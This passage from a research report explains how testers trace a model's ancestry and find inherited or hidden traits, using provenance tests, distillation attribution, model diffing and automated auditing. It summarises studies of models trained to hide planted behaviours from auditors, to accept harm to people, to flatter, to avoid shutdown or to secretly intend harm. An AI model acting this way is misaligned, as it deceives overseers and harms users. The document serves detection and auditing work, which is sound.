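Stemma had a reported AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.967. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Zhang and colleagues also set the cut-off high enough that no more than 1 per cent of unrelated pairs passed, because someone accusing a developer of copying mainly needs to avoid false accusations. At that cut-off, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 per cent).

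They also measured how much each stage of the selection contributed, using 40 questions every time:

| Questions used | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random, from those the source gets wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random, from those that pass every filter | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| Highest-ranked | 0.967 | 87.8% |

*Results for all sources, from Zhang and colleagues.*

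The answers to an ordinary benchmark do contain information about ancestry, but 40 random questions would identify only one related pair in seven. Discarding the questions that the source model gets right triples that proportion. A tester who has a suspect model's answer to every MMLU question could, in principle, go back and select the questions that reveal ancestry, but most published results give only the average score.

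Stemma's main advantage over the older test is that it copes better with differences in prompt format, which a tester often can't control in a commercial product. Base models usually receive plain text, while chat models receive each question inside a template that marks who is speaking and may add a system prompt. When Zhang and colleagues queried each model in its usual format, the older test, which matches next tokens, had an AUC of only 0.556, barely better than chance. When every model received plain text, its AUC was 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965, though Stemma still detected more related pairs at 1 per cent false positives (89.8 per cent against 81.6). The comparison isn't entirely fair to Nikolić and colleagues, because it used μ alone as the score and left out their control models.

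Stemma also remained accurate when Zhang and colleagues gave the chat models new system prompts, made them play a role or reason step by step, added retrieved documents, or changed how randomly they chose words. The AUC across these tests was 0.995. But Nief and colleagues found that changing the system prompt could almost completely hide a student's preference for an animal. A new system prompt can therefore hide a trait while leaving the fingerprint detectable.

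Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide a model's ancestry. A developer who knew that the questions came from MMLU could train the model to answer them differently, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge would weaken the test. They suggest drawing questions from several benchmarks or keeping a private set of questions.

### What a positive result is worth

False matches can outnumber true ones when few of the suspected models are related, just as false flags can outnumber real cases when a judge model looks for a rare trait. Suppose a company tests 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from its own. At Stemma's measured rates, the test would flag about 88 of the descendants and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models. Of the 187 flagged models, 88 (47 per cent) would be descendants, so an accusation based on the test alone would be wrong slightly more often than right.

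The same calculation works for any starting point if the tester uses odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (0.878 / 0.01)

A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of descent by about 88. If 1 suspect in 100 is related, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 0.89:1, which is the 47 per cent probability given above. If the tester already thinks descent is 50 per cent likely, perhaps because of a leaked model name, the probability rises to 99 per cent. If only 1 in 1,000 is related, it rises to 8 per cent. A factor of 88 is still strong evidence, since a censored reply to the older set of prompts about China multiplies the odds by at most 1.2.

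The factor is uncertain because one per cent of 672 unrelated pairs is fewer than seven pairs, and Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same pairs on which they report the result. If the false-positive rate on new models were 2 per cent, only 31 per cent of the flagged models in the example would be real descendants. A second test would help to sort the 187 flagged models only if its errors differed from those of the first. If both tests measure similarity of output, shared training data could cause false positives in both.

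### Evidence from the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes shared ancestry from shared training data. It relies on a language model's tendency to predict text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier on. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a model trained separately on the same documents would have seen them in a different order.

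The tester samples n of the suspected ancestor's training examples and records the log-probability the suspect assigns to each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the tester subtracts the log-probability that an independent reference model assigns to the same text. The tester then calculates ρ, the rank correlation between these adjusted values and the examples' positions in the training order. If the suspect is unrelated, ρ√n should roughly follow a standard normal distribution, which rarely goes above 2 or 3.

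The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, ρ√n is 1, which could easily occur by chance. With a million examples, it is 10, which has a probability of around 10⁻²³ of occurring by chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The base-rate problem is negligible at that level, because a company that tested 10,000 unrelated models with a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ would expect 0.0001 false positives in total. The test also revealed a probable labelling error. The documentation for a widely used Pythia model says it was trained on the deduplicated text, but the model showed no correlation with the order of that data and an extremely strong one (a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰) with the order of the original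 text.

Heavy retraining can defeat the test, but apparently only by damaging much of what made the base model worth copying. The three fine-tunes with the weakest evidence of ancestry were all small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their average prediction error on the original kind of data was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models.

The greater obstacle is access to the training order. Few developers publish it, so usually only the ancestor's own developer can run the test. Moonshot could use the test to look for descendants of Kimi K2.5, for example, but a customer could not use it to find out where a coding assistant came from. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest developers could release the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so outsiders can check a claim of ancestry.

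### Choosing among many possible ancestors

Each of these tests needs a candidate ancestor, and a tester who doesn't suspect a particular model will want to try many. Each added candidate raises the chance of a false positive, as each added trait does in a test for many traits. With 50 unrelated candidates and independent comparisons at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false match is 39 per cent.

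Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare all the candidates at once and return a set of possible ancestors. They first measure the average distance between the suspect's outputs and each candidate's, for example as the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ. They then test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance could explain if all the candidates were equally distant. They estimate the effect of chance by repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates within each prompt. If the closest candidate passes the test, they add it to the set and repeat the procedure with the rest. They stop when the closest remaining candidate fails, so the set may be empty or contain several generations of ancestors.

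Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 public models. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 members on average, close to the ideal of two.

They also prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set has at least a 95 per cent probability (or another level the tester chooses) of containing every true ancestor among the candidates. The number of prompts has to be large. They normally used 100,000 per model, and with far fewer, the set sometimes fell short of the chosen level.

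The guarantee limits missed ancestors, but it doesn't limit wrong accusations in the same way, because adding an unrelated model to the set cannot violate it. Some unrelated models are usually closer to a suspect than others, because they share its training data or its developer's methods. With enough prompts, the closest could stand out and join the set, much as the separately trained Pythia model passed the older test. If the true ancestor is not among the candidates, the guarantee does not apply.

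### Descent through training data alone

The results so far are mostly about copied weights. Nikolić et al. and Qiu et al. define a descendant as a model made by modifying an existing one, which excludes a student model that was trained on a teacher's text but started from different weights.

Zhang and colleagues include distilled models, but they group each one with the model whose weights it started from. For example, they count a Mistral model trained on text from a model in the R1 family as a relative of Mistral only. Stemma's detection rate therefore cannot show whether distilled models pick up their teachers' unusual mistakes.

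The test based on training order could in theory detect a student too. Kuditipudi and colleagues found faint traces of a model's training order even in the text it writes, and a student trained on that text might pick up some of them. But they tested fine-tuned models, not students with different starting weights, and the traces would probably be much weaker in such students.

Two methods from 2026 are designed to identify the teacher directly. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect answers from every candidate teacher and measure how well the student predicts them, compared with an earlier version of the student, such as its base model. The most likely teacher is the candidate whose answers became more predictable by the largest amount.

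The earlier version matters because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the student's average prediction error is 1.2 on teacher A's answers and 1.0 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's errors were 1.8 and 1.1. Training reduced the error by 0.6 for A and only 0.1 for B, which points to A even though the student predicts B's answers better. In experiments with three teachers, ranking candidates by the student's predictions alone gave the wrong teacher for every student of two of them. With the earlier version as a reference, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates almost every time. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models that developers had distilled from R1's answers.

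Deciding whether any of the candidates was a student's teacher is harder. Rawat and colleagues' stricter test detected the teacher of 13 out of 19 students. With a simple cut-off, 83 per cent of decisions were right for new students of familiar teachers, but only 61 per cent were right when the teacher was also new. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because the true teacher was among the candidates in half of the cases. The method needs token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student. It also failed completely on the R1 students when the researchers compared only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. That would be a serious problem with commercial teachers whose reasoning is hidden.

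*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only text. SCOUT replaces each word in an answer with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts the sequences of three to five of these labels. The counts describe how a model builds its sentences, whatever the subject. SCOUT makes a profile of each candidate teacher, drops the patterns that all candidates use about equally, and measures the student's distance from each profile. It then compares that distance with the other candidates' usual distance from the same profile, because some teachers have a style that is close to everyone's.

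Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that various groups had built from two of R1's distilled students, mostly through reinforcement learning. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 with each of four sets of prompts, two of mathematics problems and two of everyday requests. It also correctly found that the two Qwen models the students were trained from did not match R1. Ten of the 12 were not trained on any more of R1's text after the original distillation, so the fingerprint had survived much later training. With only five mathematics problems, SCOUT correctly identified the teacher of 10.7 of the 12 models on average.

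In controlled experiments, SCOUT detected the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never identified another model as the teacher. This is encouraging, but with no false positives among 19 students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, so we don't yet know how reliable a positive result would be in a large screening.

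Jang and colleagues also report that adding close relatives of the teacher to the candidates sharply reduces the share of exact identifications. Such relatives are hard to avoid because many current models have been trained on one another's outputs. Rawat and colleagues examined QwQ-32B, the Qwen model that supplied some of the Olmo 3 training answers, and identified R1 as its most likely teacher. They present this finding as preliminary, but if it is right, a student of QwQ could resemble R1 without having been trained on any of R1's text. Further fine-tuning on other text can also erase the signal, so a negative result does not show that a developer never used a teacher's outputs.

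The form of the answers matters, because full written solutions to mathematics problems have sentence structure to analyse, while a list of letters from a multiple-choice test does not. A developer who saves the complete responses from a benchmark run, and not just the marks, may be able to use them later to look for a teacher model.

### From ancestry to traits

A tester who knows a model's ancestor knows which traits to look for, but not whether the model has them. For example, SCOUT detected R1's style in both of the distilled R1 students that Jang and colleagues examined, and in all 12 of those students' descendants. But in Naseh and colleagues' test, R1's distilled students showed almost none of its censorship, and R1-1776, which started from R1's weights, showed none.

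One reason for the difference may be that developers have no motive to remove a fingerprint. They are unlikely to retrain a model because it gets an obscure MMLU question wrong in an unusual way or favours certain sequences of nouns and verbs, but they might try to remove political censorship or blackmail. A strong fingerprint is therefore a poor guide to how much of an unwanted trait remains.

A tester who knows a model's ancestor can use that ancestor as a positive control for any trait the ancestor shows. For Composer 2, the tester would put the same politically sensitive questions to Composer 2, its ancestor Kimi K2.5 and, as a further control, an unrelated model.

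Knowing a model's ancestry can also help after someone discovers a fault. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of an organisation that finds a problem in a base model but has no reliable record of which of its other models were derived from that one. A provenance test can identify which models to check first. The others still need checking, because the test can miss real descendants, and unrelated models can have the same fault if they learned it from the same data.

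## Which test designs can find a trait nobody has named?

A model's ancestor may have traits that nobody has noticed. To find them, a tester can give several models the same varied prompts and look for behaviour that the model shares with its ancestor but not with unrelated models.

### Comparing a model with its relatives

The full version of this design needs the model under test, its base model, its teacher (if it had one) and several unrelated models as controls. When the tester finds an odd habit in the model under test, checking the others for the same habit helps narrow down its source.

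| Base has the habit | Teacher has it | Controls have it | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The base model's weights |
| No | Yes | No | The teacher's text |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Something common to many models |
| No | No | No | The model's own later training |

Each column helps narrow down where the habit came from. If the controls share it, it is probably common and so not evidence of descent. If the base already had it, the model did not need a teacher to acquire it. If the teacher lacks it, simple copying is unlikely, though the teacher may still be responsible. In Zhao and Zhong's experiment, for example, a teacher that preferred emerald gave its student a preference for green.

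Comparing a model only with its base misses any trait that came with the base's weights. If Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 share a political slant, a list of their differences will not include it. To find such a trait, the tester has to start with the traits that distinguish Composer 2 from the controls, then keep those that Kimi shares. For a trait learned from a teacher, the tester starts with the traits that distinguish the student from its base, then keeps those that the teacher shares and the controls lack.

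A student that matches its teacher may still not have inherited the teacher's traits, because training on any teacher's answers changes a student in ways unrelated to those traits. Researchers can check this if they can train extra students. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tests whether a teacher that has trained on benchmark questions passes on what it learned. The control students learn from the same model without the benchmark training, so any gain that both groups show must come from distillation in general.

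Comparison with a clean teacher of this kind can't show whether any fine-tuned teacher would have had the same effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tests this with a placebo teacher, given the same kind of fine-tuning as the teacher with the trait, but on documents unrelated to any animal. The student, prompts and training settings stay the same.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, compared students of teachers with opposite traits. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this served its goals, and another to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test that makes a model choose between an operational goal and people's safety, the harm-accepting copy avoided harm in 25 per cent of scenarios, the harm-avoiding copy in 56 per cent and the original model in 51 per cent.

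The original and both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three answered correctly. They trained small models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM separately on each model's answers. IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 52 per cent of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 28 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59 and 31 per cent. Models trained on the original's answers scored in between, so both altered teachers had shifted their students.

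Two standard safety benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, would have missed the difference. They measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, and the students' scores on them did not consistently follow the teachers' dispositions. Reading the training data would not have helped much either. The two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2 per cent of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of training shrank the gap between the Granite students by 59 per cent and the gap between the Qwen students by 29 per cent.

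The effect also depends on the pair of models, as it did for blackmail in the independent replication. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, the three Granite students hardly differed.

### Having a model describe the differences

Tang and Yen knew which trait to measure because they had created it. A tester who doesn't know can have a language model read pairs of replies and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a third model listed the differences between the two replies. The researchers grouped similar differences and had a model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model uses more tables. A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

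They applied this to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview, and found changes that Google had not documented and nobody had set out to measure. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's replies and 13.9 per cent of the preview's. Mathematical notation rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

Kempf and colleagues report two numbers for each hypothesis. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis identifies the right model when the behaviour appears. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of 500 prompts). A method that looked only for common differences might have discarded this hypothesis.

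The same method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The method correctly found that the model's replies were shorter and less detailed, but it missed the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit replies that showed the assumption, and even on those prompts the replies rarely did.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They sort the prompts by topic. For each topic, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of replies from the two models being compared and proposes one difference. Another model then reads the proposal and a new reply, without being told which of the two models wrote it, and scores which one it fits better. The researchers keep a proposal only if these scores separate the two models on prompts that weren't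 used to form it.

Testing many proposals produces false alarms, as in a test for many traits. Pope and colleagues control these with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

It then accepts the k proposals with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share of accepted proposals that are false to about 5 per cent. If 108 of 135 proposals pass, for example, the cut-off is 0.04, whereas the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004. The looser rule suits a search whose results the tester will check again.

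To test the whole procedure, Pope and colleagues used system prompts to give a model each of 36 personas and ran the search four times per persona. Even after they excluded prompts about the persona itself, all 144 runs produced at least one proposal that a judge recognised as the hidden persona.

Pope and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B with the student that DeepSeek made from it using R1's answers. On prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 proposals passed. The student reasoned step by step, as expected, but it also rejected harm more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. They suggest that it may have picked up these tendencies from R1. That is plausible, but the original Llama model probably had little training as an assistant, so almost any assistant's answers might have had this effect. Testing a second student with a different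 teacher would have helped to show whether R1 was the source.

Another of their cases involves a trait so strange that a tester would be unlikely to think of checking for it. They changed ten facts stored in a Llama model by editing its weights directly. The model's scores on a standard yes-or-no personality test barely moved, but its longer replies kept drifting to Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and presented entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

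What the search finds also depends on the prompts. A Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter showed no validated differences from the original on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 proposed differences passed validation on prompts that asked it to complete descriptions of people and things. The search costs about nine cents per proposal, so it is affordable to run it on several very different sets of prompts.

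### Differences too small to appear in replies

A model's next-token scores can reveal changes that rarely reach its replies. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a fine-tuned model and its base on the same ordinary text, usually from the web. At each position, both models give every possible next token v a raw score, called a logit, and the researchers take the difference:

Δᵥ = (fine-tuned model's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v)

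One method is to list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then count which tokens appear most often across the lists. A model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else, although it would almost never write the word there.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama model that researchers had trained to have 52 odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several chemical elements. Tokens like these related to about a third of the habits. Running the method on Spanish text also produced colour words, which relate to a habit the model has only in Spanish.

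These tokens show the subject of a habit but not the habit. Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to a habit because they had the list of 52. An auditor without the list would still know to ask the model about chocolate, which is much better than guessing. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so it works best for comparing a model with its own base. That comparison misses anything the model inherited with the base's weights.

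Comparing a model with unrelated controls requires a method that works across architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal features. It presents the method as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", though any finding still needs testing by other means.

### Automated auditing

All of these searches use prompts chosen in advance, so they cannot follow up on a hint. An investigator agent is a language model that can follow up, because it writes each new prompt based on the tested model's earlier replies.

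In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model decided that any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

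With plain chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It did slightly worse, at 30.9 per cent, when it could also read summaries from Petri, a general-purpose auditing tool that acts out scenarios with the model. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. Petri helped the investigator identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat). But it also drew the investigator towards the problems Petri looks for, such as self-preservation, and the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for plain chat.

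The best tool raised success to 58.0 per cent. It uses a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continues as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Much of the benefit came from the helper. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with plain chat, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool.

A similar tool has the model under test write the user's side of a conversation. One of the models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so ordinary questions rarely expose this behaviour. When it wrote user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. This is encouraging for detecting traits with a narrow trigger, because the model itself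 supplied the trigger.

The average of 58 per cent combines very different results for the two ways of teaching the behaviours. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 87 and 83 per cent of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. That implies an average of about 31 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

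Training on example conversations resembles distillation more closely than training on documents does. Sheshadri and colleagues had a Claude model act out each behaviour and trained the Llama model on the resulting transcripts, which is how a student learns from a prompted teacher. Models trained on documents have read descriptions of their own behaviour, and those descriptions may be easy to draw out. A student that inherits a habit from its teacher's answers has usually read no such description, so the lower figures for models trained on transcripts are probably the better guide to inherited traits.

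The scoring was also generous, since it ignored up to nine wrong guesses. In a real audit nobody knows which guess is right, or whether any is, so each needs its own test with enough runs and suitable controls. Audits may miss very narrow traits altogether. Amram cites work by Lamerton and Roger in which black-box audits mostly failed to find a narrow secret loyalty that fine-tuning had given a model.

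### Planted traits and inherited traits

To measure how well an audit works, researchers plant known traits in models. It is uncertain how well planted traits stand in for those a model picked up by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this for methods that inspect a model's internal activity. They planted three harmless traits in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

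They then trained students on the teachers' answers, using a different base model for the student each time. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its descriptions led to the right habit 41.1 per cent of the time for directly trained models, but only 16.3 per cent for the students, even though the students showed the habits about as often as their teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the original training data leaves a clear mark inside a model, and that a student doesn't acquire this mark because it learns the habit from its teacher's ordinary writing.

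Models acquire real inherited traits in much the same way, so tests on planted traits probably make methods that look inside a model seem better than they are. The result is weaker evidence about behavioural tests, because the habits were equally visible in behaviour. It also comes from testing three trivial habits in models with about a billion parameters.

Planted traits may in one respect be harder to find than inherited ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to disclose their planted traits, but few developers would train a model to hide a trait they don't know it has. R1's stock statements about Taiwan, for instance, appear as soon as somebody asks about it.

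Planted traits also tend to be clearly defined. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that in earlier work on models that explain their own changes, researchers chose a behaviour, trained it in and then checked whether the explanation described it. An unintended side effect, such as the drift towards Albania, may not match any behaviour a researcher would have chosen. A good score on planted traits is therefore evidence that a method can find the kinds of traits people think to plant.

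### Finding a trait in the changes to the weights

A tester with access to the weights can look for a trait without any prompts about it. Egan and colleagues designed STIFLE for a developer who suspects that a teacher model is passing on something unwanted but doesn't know what. The teacher model generates several datasets on different tasks. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how the weights changed.

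Each change combines a trait with useful skills. The method assumes that the trait enters every dataset to about the same degree, because the teacher has it whatever it is writing about, while different tasks call on a skill to different degrees. Suppose there are four datasets, and these numbers give how far each one moved the weights in the direction of the trait and of one skill:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
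|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

In the average change, skill outweighs the trait by five to one. Dividing each mean by its variance makes the trait outweigh skill by about 180 to one.

In practice the developer doesn't know which direction is the trait, so the method works on all of them together. It multiplies the mean change Δ̄ by the inverse of the matrix S, which records how the changes vary and vary together across datasets:

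estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

In the example, the trait and skill numbers are uncorrelated, so S contains only the two variances and the formula reduces to the simple division. Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true direction when the trait is much steadier across datasets than any skill. They measure unsteadiness by ρ, the variance divided by the squared mean. Apart from a small error term, the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most (ρ of the trait / ρ of the steadiest skill)². In the example, this bound is (0.01/0.36)², which is less than a thousandth.

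The estimate is only a list of numbers, and the developer still has to find out what it does. Egan and colleagues did this by changing a student's weights along the estimated direction:

new weights = student's weights − α × (the student's change along the direction)

At α = 1, this removes the change and most of the learned preference for an animal. Larger values overshoot, so at α = 6 the change is five times its original size with the opposite sign. With α between about 5 and 8, the students began to mention their animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a developer who had never thought of owls could have identified the trait. At higher values, the students produced gibberish.

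Pushing a student the opposite way from its training makes it mention the animal again, which is odd. The theory predicts that the trait component will grow, but it doesn't explain why a reversed preference for owls should still produce talk of owls. The developer only needs to learn the subject of the trait, though, and can then test for it in the ordinary way.

The evidence so far comes only from Qwen2.5-7B, with small LoRA updates and preferences for animals. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the developer must check that amplifying that direction changes the student's dispositions and not just its competence.

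Traits that depend on the subject may be a more serious problem. If the trait numbers in the example were 0.1, 1.9, 0.1 and 1.9, their mean would still be 1, but the variance would be 0.81 and the ratio would fall to 1.2. The estimate would then mix trait and skill. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait passed on so unevenly is not much of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. This argument is less convincing for a trait like political censorship. A teacher might show almost none of it in mathematics answers and a lot in history answers, and the student could still censor history every time. Egan and colleagues did not test such traits and leave them to future work.

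Fine-tuning can also help expose a habit that a model shows only in narrow situations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) covers five such habits, including laziness and avoiding shutdown. When the researchers fine-tuned only 5 per cent of each model's weights, the habit spread to other situations faster than it did in a control model that started without it. The difference was usually clearest when they trained 3 to 10 per cent of the weights. A judge scored each model for the habit in question, so the method is better suited to testing for a suspected habit than to finding one nobody has named.

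### Putting a hidden trait into words

A developer who has the training data can look for the trait there, even if the data consists of number lists. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the usual experiment, in which a system prompt gives the teacher its love of cats. They ask which system prompt would make the same model most likely to write those lists. For a prompt s, the average prediction error on the data is

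error(s) = H + D(s)

Here H is the randomness in the teacher's own choices, which no prompt can remove, and D(s) is the extra error from using s in place of the teacher's real prompt. D(s) is never negative and is zero when s is the real prompt, so in theory minimising the error recovers the prompt.

Searching all possible texts is impractical, but numbers are easy to adjust gradually, so Hu and colleagues first find a string of numbers that works well in place of the system prompt. They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words and build an answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. For lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed and revised guesses at the prompt, it succeeded in none of 20 attempts.

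The method also found the animal in data that had little effect on the student. Llama students, for example, hardly acquired their teacher's preference, but the animal still appeared in the recovered prompts. A positive result therefore shows that the data carries a trait, and the developer still has to test whether the student acquired it. The method can also miss a trait that the student did acquire, because one short prompt may describe only the strongest of several traits in a dataset. Some recovered prompts also contain invented details. One, from data that researchers had selected to encourage flattery, included irrelevant remarks about carbohydrates.

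Amram tested whether a base model can detect a hidden intention in a model's ordinary answers. A system prompt told an Olmo model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should be helpful and honest. It then gave normal advice on everyday dilemmas, and filters removed anything suspicious. Amram computed how likely the Olmo base model was to write each answer after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to do harm, and after a neutral description:

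score = log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description)

A single answer provides little information, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The totals separated the model prompted to be secretly harmful from one without the prompt with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram asked models which prompt had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.48 and the Olmo model that had written them had 0.36, both no better than chance. A judge model that reads replies in the usual way can evidently miss information they contain.

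Adding up scores helps because the signal grows faster than the noise. In another test, which used number lists from models with a preference for owls or trains, a single list gave an AUC of 0.62. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, adding up the scores of 30 lists should raise the AUC to about 0.95, and Amram measured 0.96.

The signal also persisted across models. A Qwen base model reading Olmo's answers reached an AUC of 0.82. When Amram trained students on the filtered answers and sampled them without a system prompt, the Olmo base model distinguished students of the secretly harmful model from control students with an AUC of 0.94. Yet those students were no more harmful than the controls in tests that gave them a chance to do harm. The signal may therefore show which model a student learned from rather than a trait that matters to users.

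This method needs a list of candidate traits, so it cannot find one that nobody has named. With six candidate prompts and 30 answers, the base model picked the right prompt 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. A vague description, such as an assistant with some hidden intention, cannot replace the list. That description also flagged the owl-loving model, which had no hidden intention, so it mostly detects that a model had some kind of system prompt. A tester could instead take candidates from an investigator agent's ten guesses or from a recovered prompt, and use the base model to choose between them.

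### Who can use these methods

The methods differ greatly in the access they require.

| Method | What the tester needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies (Kempf, Pope and their colleagues) | Ability to query the model, its ancestor and controls | Anyone, if the ancestor is known and still available |
| Investigator agent with plain chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Ability to query the model | Anyone |
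| Investigator agent with the best tool | Ability to have the model continue raw text | Anyone for open-weight models, otherwise mainly the developer |
| Base model as detector (Amram) | The model's answers, an open base model and a list of candidate traits | Anyone |
| Comparing next-token scores (Kocher and colleagues) | Full scores from the model and its base | Anyone if both have open weights, otherwise the developer |
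| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | A base model to fine-tune and a teacher to write several datasets | The student's developer, or anyone if both models are open |
| Recovering a prompt (Hu and colleagues) | The training data and the weights of a suitable model | The student's developer |
| Extra students with other teachers (Tang and Yen) | Ability to train both teachers and students | Developers and research groups |

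The most informative comparisons are often the hardest for outsiders to make. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results when comparing a model with a reference model, but they note that many leading models have no natural reference. A company that trains a model from start to finish may never release the version from before fine-tuning, and a distilled model's teacher may have been an unreleased internal model.

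Composer 2 is a relatively easy case because anyone can download its base, Kimi K2.5. A customer could have another model list the habits that Composer 2 shares with Kimi K2.5 but not with unrelated coding models. Cursor could also compare next-token scores at every stage of its own training. But finding out whether one of Kimi K2.5's habits came from an earlier teacher would require Moonshot's training data, which probably only Moonshot has.

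## Is it enough to test a model only on the cases that matter to its user?

Few customers have the training data, earlier model versions or staff needed to search thoroughly for unknown traits, but they can all test the model on their own work. Whether that is enough depends on how stable the work is and who else the model's output affects.

### The case for testing only one's own work

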